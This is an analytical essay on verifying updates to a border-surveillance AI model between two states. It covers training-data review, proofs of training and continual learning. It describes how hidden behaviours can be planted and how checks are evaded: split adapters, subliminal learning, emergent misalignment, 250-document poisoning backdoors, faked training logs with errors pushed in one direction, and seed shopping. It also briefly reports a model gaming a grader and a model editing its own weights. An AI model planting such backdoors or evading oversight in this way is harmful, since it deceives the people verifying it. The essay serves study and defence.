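Two updates that are each safe alone can make a model unsafe when combined. Suppose the border model reports an attack whenever an internal score goes above 1.0, and a supply convoy at night scores 0.5. An adapter for the new drone raises the convoy's score by 0.3, and another for a new radar does the same. With either adapter alone, the score is 0.8 and the patrol holds, so each adapter would pass State B's convoy tests. With both, the score is 1.1 and the model reports an attack.

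This could happen by accident, or State A could divide a harmful change into parts that pass review separately. The arithmetic in a single layer gives no warning, since the two deltas simply add up:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

One adapter's effect can depend on what the other has already changed, both at thresholds like the one in the example and in later layers. Adding two rank-16 deltas can also produce a delta of rank 32, so a detector calibrated for single adapters may no longer work. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite a study in which backdoors spread through reused adapters, which suggests that reviewers should not assume an adapter is safe just because it was safe elsewhere.

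If State A had ten optional adapters and could load any selection of them, State B would have 1,023 combinations to test besides the original model. At a week each, that would take nearly 20 years. The states can avoid most of this testing by approving complete models instead of adapters. Each signature would then cover the old weights and every adapter loaded with them, and any combination without a signature would violate the agreement. Ten successive updates would give State B only ten versions to test.

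The reviewers should compare each version with the last fully inspected model as well as with the version just before it, because many small changes can add up to a large one. They can subtract the inspected weights from the new ones and examine the total delta with the same methods. If State A had put half of a convoy rule in its third update and the other half in its seventh, this would be the first comparison to contain both.

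## Does approving the training data settle what a model will learn?

Finding two halves of a convoy rule in the weights takes specialised methods that can miss it, but anyone can watch a recording of a supply convoy and see that State A has labelled it an attack. State B's reviewers might therefore prefer to watch the 5,000 recordings behind the drone update and approve or reject those. The labels also show intent, because State A would find it hard to explain 200 convoys labelled as attacks. State A could also keep its weights private. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would similarly have developers publish their training data but not their weights, according to Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Alignment Forecasting*.

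Approving the data would settle what the model learns only if harmful data looks harmful, reviewers can find it, and harmless data teaches nothing beyond what it says. Experiments since 2025 cast doubt on all three. (Whether State A really trained on the approved data is a separate problem.)

### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a freely available Qwen model that has seven billion weights:

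1. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They threw out every answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on these lists without telling it about the animal.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

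When the animal was the wolf, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The students' results depended on the standing instruction, a short text placed before every conversation. With Qwen's default instruction in both training and testing, the best student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. With an instruction that called the model ChatGPT, the best student reached 97.9%. The 10,000 lists contained only numbers, so a reviewer who read them all would have found no mention of wolves.

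Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. The idea is easiest to see in a model that outputs a single number. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the original weights by a list of small changes, d. For a given input, let the list g record how much the output moves when each weight moves. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about g·d (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). A small training step of size η, which pulls the student's output towards the teacher's, changes the student's weights by η(g·d)g. To see how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d in the same way:

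η(g·d)g · d = η(g·d)²

A square is never negative, so this step can't push the student away from the teacher, whether the input shows a drone, a convoy or a list of numbers. The argument assumes that both models start from the same weights, and it covers only one small step. It doesn't show that any particular trait will appear in the student's answers.

Experiments suggest that a student is much more likely to pick up its teacher's preferences when both start from the same model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), training a Qwen model on number lists from an OLMo model did not increase its preference for cats, dogs or tigers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly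 than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their original training data, 19% of students did, with a median gain of less than one point.

State A's border model shares its starting weights with the general model behind it. If State A used the general model to write descriptions of the drone footage, the border model could pick up that model's traits by training on them. A love of wolves is a harmless example, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on tasks can spread in the same way.

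The effect is fragile. When Nief and colleagues removed the standing instruction, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, although Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights of a much smaller model. This makes accidents less likely, but it gives State B little protection against a deliberate attempt. The border model probably runs with the same standing instruction every time, and State A could generate a hundred datasets in a laboratory and submit whichever one worked.

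### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training data with a narrow, visible flaw can also do much wider damage. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code and no warning. When asked about other subjects, the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports this behavior in about 20% of GPT-4o's responses and about 50% of GPT-4.1's. A programmer who reviewed the data could have found the security holes, but would probably have expected the model only to write bad code.

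The effect, known as emergent misalignment, varies between models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in all four model families tested, including in a model with 397 billion weights. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites earlier work that found no effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

Training data can have broad effects even if it contains nothing harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), training a model to express unpopular tastes in art caused some emergent misalignment. Describing bad behaviour can also encourage it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about misaligned AI to the original training data made models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%.

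In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems search for more cases like these and collected 6,575 small training sets that changed a model's behaviour in an unrelated area. Many looked as natural as real training data. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. For 72% of the sets, the side effect also appeared in all five other models the researchers tried. The effects were often modest, and some vanished when the researchers repeated the training.

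This has also happened by accident at a leading lab. Ye and colleagues mention that training Claude Opus 4.7 on a business-skills dataset made the model more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after release and left that part of the training out of the next version.

The usual remedies for misalignment, such as mixing harmless data into the training set, can hide it without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. They also trained a model on insecure code mixed with four times as much helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard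 questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they asked for the answers in the format of a computer program.

Two other remedies left similar gaps. One was to train the model afterwards on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The other was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is wanted, so that the behaviour is less likely to become a general habit.

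These experiments still give State B a reason to read the data. The cues that set off the misbehaviour came from the training examples, so reviewers who have read the examples know which cues to include in their tests. If State A filmed every new drone in one valley at dusk, State B should test how the updated model handles a convoy in that valley at dusk.

### 250 documents among 10 million

Reviewers may also fail to find harmful data that they would recognise on sight. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text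 as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But they tested only simple behaviours, and teaching a model a rule about convoys might take more poisoned examples than teaching it to produce gibberish. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened a backdoor.

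Suppose State A proposes a large update trained on 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. If State B's reviewers read n documents at random and recognise every poisoned one they see, their chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)ⁿ

| Documents read | Chance of finding a poisoned one | Poisoned documents found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 22% | 0.25 |
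| 50,000 | 71% | 1.25 |
| 120,000 | 95% | 3 |

At two minutes per document, reading 120,000 would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of work for one person. Finding one of the 250 would be enough to stop the approval, but the reviewers still wouldn't know where the other 249 were.

The drone update is small enough to avoid this problem, because four reviewers working at the same speed could watch all 5,000 recordings in about a week. Sampling becomes necessary for much larger updates and for the data used to train the original model.

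### Reviewers that read everything

An AI reviewer could read all 10 million documents. Suppose it flags 90% of the 250 poisoned ones and 0.1% of the others. People would then have to check 225 poisoned documents and about 10,000 false alarms. That is about as much reading as the random sample of 10,000, which would contain only 0.25 poisoned documents on average. The AI would miss 25 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. AI reviewers could therefore largely solve the sampling problem for documents that look suspicious on their own.

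Anthropic already uses AI to review models' behaviour during training on a large scale. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes how an older model summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated how concerning they were. Researchers read the summaries and found that in about 0.1% of training episodes, the model being trained had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose.

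AI reviewers do much worse when no single document looks wrong. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers and a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read datasets and pick which of eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several, so a random guess was right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and the model 86%. When only the behaviour a dataset was designed to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. Three AI auditors screened the full collection, and 20% of the datasets got past all three.

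Chen and colleagues asked AI models to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a failure such as deception. On a test where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%, no better than guessing. A more structured method reached 69.7%. An AI agent searched the dataset, and a second step rated how strongly and broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with how common each failure was and how often the original model already showed it. The method could help State B decide which data to question, but it is too unreliable to justify signing.

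One can also forecast the effect of data without judging its content. In *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), neither a keyword search nor an older AI model, GPT-4o, found any of four hidden preferences in filtered training data. The researchers then ran the original model on the data, averaged its activations, and added that average back while the model answered test questions. This method predicted that one dataset would raise a preference for pandas from 13.4% to 25.8%, and training raised it to 30.0%. It predicted that another would raise a preference for New York from 75.8% to 83.0%, but training cut it to 3.4%. The researchers also used whichever strength of the addition gave the best result, which a reviewer couldn't do before training.

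The method takes about a fifth as much computing time as training. That would be a useful saving on a large update, but the drone update takes about four minutes to train, so the states may as well train it and test the result.

Whichever method the states choose, State B should bring its own AI reviewer into the sealed room, because State A could train a reviewer to overlook data that State A had poisoned.

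### Rules on where data may come from

The states could also restrict the sources of training data. A ban on data written by the operator's own models would remove the strongest known form of subliminal learning, provided it covered every model that shares starting weights with the border model. It wouldn't keep out insecure code or poisoned documents written by people. It would also be hard to enforce, because text doesn't reliably show which model wrote it. Camera recordings are easier to trace, but State A might still use its own model to label them.

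The ban would be expensive for general-purpose models. Anthropic, for example, trained Opus 4.8 partly on data generated by other models. In the border case, people could label the 5,000 recordings, or the states could use a model from an unrelated family. Lists of numbers rarely transmit much of a model's preferences to another family, but Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which filtered ordinary text did.

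If State A must use data from its own models, Egan and colleagues propose a way to look for traits that nobody has thought to test for. One teacher model generates datasets for several unrelated tasks, and the reviewers fine-tune the original model on each dataset separately. A trait of the teacher should appear in every weight delta to about the same extent, while the skills needed for each task vary. The method therefore scores each pattern by dividing its average strength by its variance. Suppose a trait contributes 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to three deltas. Its average is 1 and its variance is about 0.007, so it scores 150. A skill that contributes 2, 5 and 8 has a higher average of 5, but its variance is 6, so it scores only 0.8.

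The reviewers can then amplify the pattern that stands out and see which topics start to appear in the model's output. This worked for animal preferences in a model with seven billion weights. But the method assumes that the trait is present in all the datasets, so State A could defeat it by planting the trait in only one.

With a shared pool, both states would contribute data, inspect it over several months and fix the pool's contents with a hash. Neither could then slip in a document at the last minute, and reviewers wouldn't have to start again for every update. But State A could still plant a behaviour by choosing which data to take from the pool. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs of better and worse answers from an existing collection. Training on the selected pairs made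 several models more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on what the researchers had selected for.

The states could prevent this by training on the whole pool, or by drawing a sample using a random number that both help generate. State A would also have to check State B's contributions, since State B could poison the pool just as easily. State A's best drone footage is secret, so it couldn't go into the pool.

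That footage would have to stay in the sealed room. Reviewing it there limits what State B can take away, but it doesn't make a hidden trait or an unexpected side effect easier to recognise. State A could reveal less about its cameras by letting State B's AI reviewer watch all 5,000 recordings and showing State B's officers only the ones it flags. If it flagged 1%, the officers would see 50 recordings. The machine that ran the reviewer could never leave the room, because its memory might still contain the other 4,950.

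## Can a party prove that an update came from the approved training run?

State B's reviewers have watched all 5,000 recordings, read the training code and approved both. State A then runs the training and hands over a file of weights. Nothing in the file shows that State A used those recordings and no others. State A could have added 200 mislabelled recordings of convoys, or edited the weights by hand afterwards, and the material that State B reviewed would look the same.

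State A therefore has to prove that it started from the approved checkpoint, trained on the approved data by the approved method, and ended with exactly the weights that both sides are about to sign. Training takes the model through a long series of versions:

M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … → M_N

M₀ must match the approved checkpoint, and M_N must match the file awaiting signature. Each later version must follow from the previous one and the next batch of approved recordings. Any tampering has to happen in a step from one version to the next.

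To prove that an update came from the approved run, State A has to commit to its data and method beforehand and keep evidence while it trains. Examining the finished weights isn't enough, because tests of whether a large model trained on a particular example can't reliably confirm or refute it (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, 2025).

The drone update takes so little time to train that the two sides can repeat the whole run in the sealed room. A much larger update might occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and State B couldn't repeat that. It could instead rerun a random sample of the training, or ask State A for a mathematical proof that covers every step.

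### Rerunning part of a run

To restart training from the middle, State B needs a record of the training state at that point. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) save the weights, the running averages that the training method keeps for each weight, the position in the data, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generator. Together these make up an intermediate checkpoint. If State A leaves any of them out, the rerun can differ from the original run even though the saved weights look plausible. The steps between one checkpoint and the next form a segment. To check a segment, State B loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the same batches and compares its result with the next checkpoint.

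Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted developers to be able to show that they had trained a model and not stolen it, and customers to be able to check training they had paid for. The developer logs the weights at intervals, the examples behind each step, signatures of the data, and the settings. Because chips round differently, an honest rerun rarely lands on exactly the same weights. The verifier therefore accepts a segment if the distance d between the logged weights and the rerun weights is small enough, a test that *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) sets out in this form:

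d(logged weights, rerun weights) ≤ ε

Jia and colleagues saved work by rerunning only the largest updates from each pass through the data, since they expected faked logs to contain big jumps. In 2023 Shavit proposed that inspectors check compliance with rules on large training runs in a similar way, by rerunning parts of a developer's declared run.

Cheats could exploit both the tolerance and the choice of the largest updates. Zhang and colleagues made a fake training history for a finished model, for example by placing checkpoints on a straight line from a starting point to the final weights. The weights at neighbouring checkpoints were so similar that each difference fell within the tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this worked only when the log had many training steps between checkpoints. In one test the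 tolerance allowed the weights to differ by 10% after 100 steps, and a verifier could stop the attack by demanding checkpoints more often. But they also built attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. They showed that a cheat can steer a verifier who checks only the largest updates towards segments of the cheat's choosing. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training behaves.

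The tolerance is dangerous because State A could make many small errors add up to a large change. Suppose each of 1,000 segments may be off by 0.1% of the size of the whole update. Ordinary rounding errors point in random directions and mostly cancel, so the total error is about √1,000 × 0.1%, or 3%. If State A pushes every error in the same direction, the total is 1,000 × 0.1%, or 100%. It could then add a hidden change as large as the update while every segment passed. Real training can amplify or dampen errors along the way, but errors pushed in one direction would still add up to more than random ones.

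### Sealing the record before the check

Later schemes make the trainer commit to its record before anyone chooses what to check. After each step, State A hashes its results together with the previous hash, so it can't rewrite one step without changing every hash after it. After State A hands over the last hash, the two sides use random numbers that neither controls to choose which segments to rerun.

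*Trusting What You Cannot See* introduced AFTUNE, a system that divides a training run by layers as well as by steps. A protected processor too small to hold the whole model can then rerun, say, four layers over 16 steps. Recording the evidence lengthened training by 11% to 28% for a model with 14 billion weights and by 18% to 36% for one with eight billion. With the least demanding settings for the larger model, the record of training on 2,048 examples took up 179 gigabytes, and each check took about two minutes.

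AFTUNE still accepts small numerical differences. In its designers' experiments, planting a backdoor required weight changes orders of magnitude larger than normal rounding errors. This is reassuring about a single crude edit, but less so about small changes spread over many segments. The system also depends on a protected processor that State A would physically control, so the border states would do better to rerun the segments on their own clusters in the sealed room.

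Xia and colleagues allowed no tolerance. They made the chips add numbers in a repeatable order and reran 2,100 steps of adapter training on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. For a model with 7 billion weights, the whole procedure increased training time by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the training texts. Nearly all of the increase came from the slower arithmetic.

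They also tried a full audit on a model of that size, trained for 100 steps. They misreported the model's error at one step, misreported the size of the update at another, and skipped the update at a third. The audit drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed, but the eighth failed because the log gave the size of the update as zero and the rerun gave 0.085. The audit stopped there, but separate checks of the other two altered steps caught both. The training took about six minutes and the audit about two and a half.

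These exact reruns need the same type of chip and the same software as the original run, which is a problem if State B doesn't trust State A's chips. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction for a model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can rerun any step of its original training on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get identical bits. To achieve this, the team fixed the order of every addition, computed each random number from the seed (the number that starts the random choices) and its position in the sequence, and made the order of the data independent of how many chips were in use. No single ordinary machine could repeat the whole run, so the team intends many auditors to check a few steps each.

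Training on 48 chips took a month, at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary software. On 16 chips, the 16-bit version was about 11 times slower than ordinary software. If the same slowdown applied to the drone update, its training would take 45 minutes instead of four. State A could easily accept that, but a company that already spends months training its largest model could not accept the same slowdown. The arithmetic library is also proprietary, so rivals would have to inspect it closely or write their own.

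### How many segments to rerun

Suppose State A tampered with 10 of the 1,000 training segments for a large update. Each random rerun has a 1% chance of picking one of them, so, as with the audits of border requests, State B needs 299 reruns for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If State B never picks the same segment twice, it needs only 258, because each clean segment it rules out makes the altered ones a larger share of the rest.

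| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Different segments to rerun for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 1 | 950 |

A company that skipped a tenth of the training to save money would be easy to catch. But if State A wanted to plant a rule about convoys, it would try to alter as few segments as possible, and one might be enough. It could change the weights in that segment and then carry out the rest of the training honestly from the altered version. Every later segment would pass inspection because each follows correctly from the one before. To be 95% sure of catching the change, State B would have to rerun nearly all of the training.

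A party can improve its odds of catching tampering by checking where it is most likely. For instance, extra or altered recordings have to enter the model through its first layers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* gives an example in which a tenth of the training data is poisoned. Randomly checking 20% of all blocks would have a 36% chance of catching this, while checking only 10% of the input blocks would have a 98% chance.

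The log can also help State B choose which steps to check. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by sudden changes in the model's error and by the size of the update, and drew most of their checks from the top of the list. They altered five steps out of 200 and calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of including an altered step. When they quadrupled the learning rate at those steps, 19 checks were enough, compared with 74 chosen at random. But when they skipped the updates, the ranking did worse than random choice in two of three runs and needed 92 checks. State A knows how the ranking works and would try to make its tampering look ordinary, so State B should still choose a large share of its checks at random.

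### Proving a run without showing it

Reruns require the recordings and weights to be in the sealed room. With a zero-knowledge proof, State B could check the training without seeing either.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose State A wants to prove that a new weight is the sum of an old weight w and a change c, while keeping all three numbers secret. The two sides agree on a number g and a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from gˣ to x. State A publishes g raised to each of its three secret numbers. State B multiplies the first two results and checks that it gets the third, because

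gʷ × gᶜ = gʷ⁺ᶜ

State B now knows that the sum is right but not what the numbers are. (Real schemes also mix in random numbers, so that State B can't test its guesses.)

A training step involves billions of multiplications and additions, too many to prove one by one, so State A encodes a whole table of calculations as a polynomial and State B tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable can agree at no more than d points. State B chooses from about 2²⁵⁴ points, so a wrong result has almost no chance of passing. For operations that don't reduce to sums and products, such as exponentials, State A proves that each input and its output appear together in a public table. It can also prove that every recording it used belongs to the approved set without revealing when it used each one. Linking the proofs of successive steps covers the entire run, including a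 single altered segment that rerunning randomly chosen segments would probably miss.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such proofs for adapter training on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using a system called *zkLoRA*, later renamed VeriLoRA. The proofs hide the original weights, the adapter and the training data. For one training step on one example, a single chip took two to four minutes to generate the proof and another three to nine minutes to compute the commitments it relies on. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

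State A's drone update goes through 5,000 recordings three times, so the proofs must cover 15,000 examples. The slowest model tested took about 13 minutes per example. At that rate, the proofs would take 139 days on one chip, or about nine days on 16. The border model is larger, so its proofs would probably take longer.

Akgül and colleagues report much faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step for adapters of rank 8 to 16. Their system combines the steps into one final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. It can also enforce quotas, such as allowing convoys in no more than 5% of the examples in each pass. At their batch size of 64 examples per step, the proofs for the drone update would take about two hours. Because this is so far below the estimate of several months of chip time, State B should insist on a trial with the border model before relying on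 it.

Both systems use whole-number arithmetic, as the proofs for running a model do, so they don't reproduce the chips' rounding. Akgül and colleagues found that this raised perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. Their proofs also allow small deviations at each step, which brings back some of the drift that exact reruns avoid. The two sides should therefore sign and install the exact weights named in the proof, not a similar version that State A trained in the usual way.

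None of this has been tried on the largest models. Shavit judged in 2023 that zero-knowledge proofs couldn't efficiently cover long training runs for models with billions of weights, and Baker and colleagues later reported an estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, think a different design could add only 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a model the size of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. The trainer would hash several intermediate results in every layer at every step, while taps recorded hashes of the traffic between machines. When challenged, the trainer would prove that a random sample of these results was correct under the chips' own arithmetic.

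These figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built. The paper gives an estimate of about three years for a proof of concept and lists 13 unsolved problems. Its design covers only the original training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, and the proposed taps can't observe traffic inside a single server. The design also relies on sampling, so one altered step in a long run could again go unnoticed.

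### Why adapters are the easiest case

Training an adapter changes far fewer numbers than training the full model. The border model has about 21.5 billion weights, and a rank-16 adapter has 84 million. A common training method, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every number it trains, so an intermediate checkpoint holds three times as many numbers as the part being trained. At two bytes per number, a checkpoint takes up 129 gigabytes for the full model and about half a gigabyte for the adapter. State A could save 1,000 adapter checkpoints on one ordinary disk, while 1,000 checkpoints of the full model would fill 129 terabytes. The original weights don't change during adapter training, so State A has to commit to them only once.

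The saving in computation is smaller. Training still has to run every recording forward through all 21.5 billion weights and pass the error signal back through the layers to reach the adapter. A rerun has to repeat this work, and a zero-knowledge proof has to cover it.

### One recipe, many models

Even a perfect proof of training leaves State A free to choose among the different models that one recipe can produce. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports results from 36 fine-tuning recipes, each run 59 times. One recipe used 2,000 examples to train a model to spot made-up answers. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the examples drawn from a larger pool, their order and the starting values of any new weights. Most runs scored about 97%, but about one in five fell below the required score, and several did little better than guessing. Hardly any run scored near the average,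 which fell between the two groups.

The study measured accuracy rather than safety, but State A could search for a harmful run in the same way. If one seed in 100 produced a model that mistakes night convoys for attacks, State A could try 299 seeds in its laboratory within 20 hours and have a 95% chance of finding such a seed. It could then declare that seed, repeat the run under full supervision and pass every check without falsifying anything.

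A jointly generated seed would prevent this, provided State A has committed to everything else first. The two sides would also need a rule that a restarted run uses the same seed unless both agree to change it. Otherwise, State A could blame a power failure whenever it disliked a result and try again with a new seed.

A jointly chosen seed can still produce a bad model by chance. State A could run the recipe 59 times beforehand, which would take about four hours. If every run met the standard, both sides could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs would fail. They would still have to test the model from the final run, because models with similar accuracy can disagree on individual cases.

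Verifying a run also doesn't correct flaws in what both sides approved. Xia and colleagues don't count harmful data as cheating in their audit if the trainer committed to it beforehand, and Donaghy and colleagues note that full auditability doesn't remove a model's biases. State B does learn that any hidden behaviour must come from the old checkpoint, the data or the method, all of which its reviewers have had a chance to examine. If the reviewers overlooked 200 mislabelled convoys among the recordings, an honest rerun would reproduce the dangerous model bit for bit.

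## Can systems that keep learning fit either design?

A verifier can rerun or prove a training run only if the run ends. State A trains the drone update and stops, and then both states review and sign one file. *Continual learning* keeps changing a system's weights or stored memory while the system is in use. State A's model might then assess an incident at noon differently because of data it received at 10:00. Whether this violates a freeze or needs a new signature depends largely on where the system stores what it learned.

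### Where a system keeps what it learns

The simplest place for a system to store what it learns is a text file, such as State A's file of corrected mistakes. Some chat assistants already have this kind of memory. *Select-TTT* (2026) describes how such systems keep the stored material outside the model's weights and usually choose what to read by its similarity to the question.

State A could also train an adapter for each border post, so that a mountain post's model learns about snow and a coastal post's learns about gulls. Fine-tuning services already train a separate model on each customer's data, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*. With 40 posts, State B would have 40 models to approve, even if State A never updated any of them again.

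In *test-time training*, the model changes its weights while it works on a request. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) explains the idea with a toy language model that reads a text one token at a time. The model guesses each token before seeing it, measures its error ℓ, and adjusts its weights to make that error smaller:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

∇ℓ measures how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the step size. This is ordinary training, except that the training text is the user's request. By the end of a long patrol report, the model is using weights that nobody has inspected.

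Many designs limit these changes to a small set of *fast weights* and leave the rest alone. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the model writes what it reads in the prompt into fast weights and uses them for later tokens. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026), a model with such weights read four million tokens from each of six fields in turn, including law and mathematics, and often lost what it had gained in one field as it read the next. *Introducing Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz and Mirrokni at Google, describes an experimental model called Hope whose parts update at many different rates, so it has no single boundary between fast and slow weights.

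Other systems make lasting changes. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) includes prompts for turning a passage into a list of implications or into questions and answers, which then serve as training text. Nobody could approve this text before the model writes it. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), the model also selects which of its parts to update with each new text. Earlier updates influence that selection, so they change how the model learns as well as the information it stores.

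Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) showed in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model can improve itself without training. They gave a Qwen model with 27 billion weights its own graded answers to maths problems and let it write code that edited its weights. The model tested each edit and could withdraw it, which it did five times in eight sessions. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. A smaller model, with nine billion weights, reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

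These sessions took a few hours on a single chip and used only the computations needed to answer questions. Inspectors looking for signs of training might therefore see nothing unusual, although the new weights would have a different hash.

Cursor retrains all the weights of Composer, its programming model, on user feedback. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it if it passes. In a trial with users, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

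| Where the change is stored | Does the approved weight file change? | How State A can undo the change |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory files | no | delete the notes |
| An adapter loaded beside the weights | no | unload the adapter |
| Fast weights changed during a request | no, unless State A saves them | reset them to their starting values |
| The model's main weights | yes, once State A saves them | reinstall an approved checkpoint |

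A hash of the stored file would detect only the last of these changes. In the subtitle of *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) advertise models that update their own weights "without changing the file they ship". A freeze therefore has to cover fast weights as well as separately loaded adapters.

### A note that acts like a new weight

The model's behaviour can change even if every weight stays fixed. Suppose an officer's note reads, "White trucks near the northern bridge after dark were hostile last week." State B's supply trucks are white. The next night, the model reports a convoy of them as an attack. Without the note, it would have told the patrol to hold. State A hasn't changed the weights, and a rerun that includes the note gives the same wrong verdict, so the audit finds nothing wrong.

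At Google Research, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that text in a prompt can have exactly the same effect as a small change in the weights. In a language model, a step called attention collects information from the surrounding text and passes it to a layer that multiplies it by a matrix W. A one-number version shows the idea:

1. Without the note, attention passes on 5. If W is 2, the layer computes 2 × 5 = 10.
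2. With the note, attention passes on 6, and the layer computes 2 × 6 = 12.
3. If State A deleted the note and raised W to 2.4, the layer would compute 2.4 × 5 = 12 again.

In a real layer, attention passes on a list of numbers. Call the list without the note a, and the change caused by the note δ. The smallest weight change with the same effect is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. (In the example, this is 2 × 1 × 5 / 25 = 0.4.) The change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. The computer never actually makes this change. It only produces the output that the change would have produced.

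The result assumes that a isn't zero, and it needs a different weight change for each token the model processes. If another request had produced 10 without the note and 11 with it, W would have to rise to 2.2 instead of 2.4. So no single change to the weights can generally replace the note exactly. But Dherin and colleagues found fixed changes that approximated a prompt's effect in a one-layer model, and the approximation improved as they fitted it to more requests.

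They checked the exact version on a ten-layer model trained to fit simple linear relationships, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the mathematics to every position in the text and to later layers of more realistic networks. They tested it on a five-layer model with similar tasks, but only for one step of output. They did not establish how the implied changes behave when a large language model writes a whole report.

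A treaty that bans weight changes can therefore forbid one method while permitting another with nearly the same effect. State A may install the officer's note but not the fixed weight change that imitates it. Treating every prompt as an illegal update would forbid State A from using the model at all, because the equation applies to everything the model reads, including the radar data. Notes also have practical advantages over weight changes, because inspectors can read them and State A can delete them.

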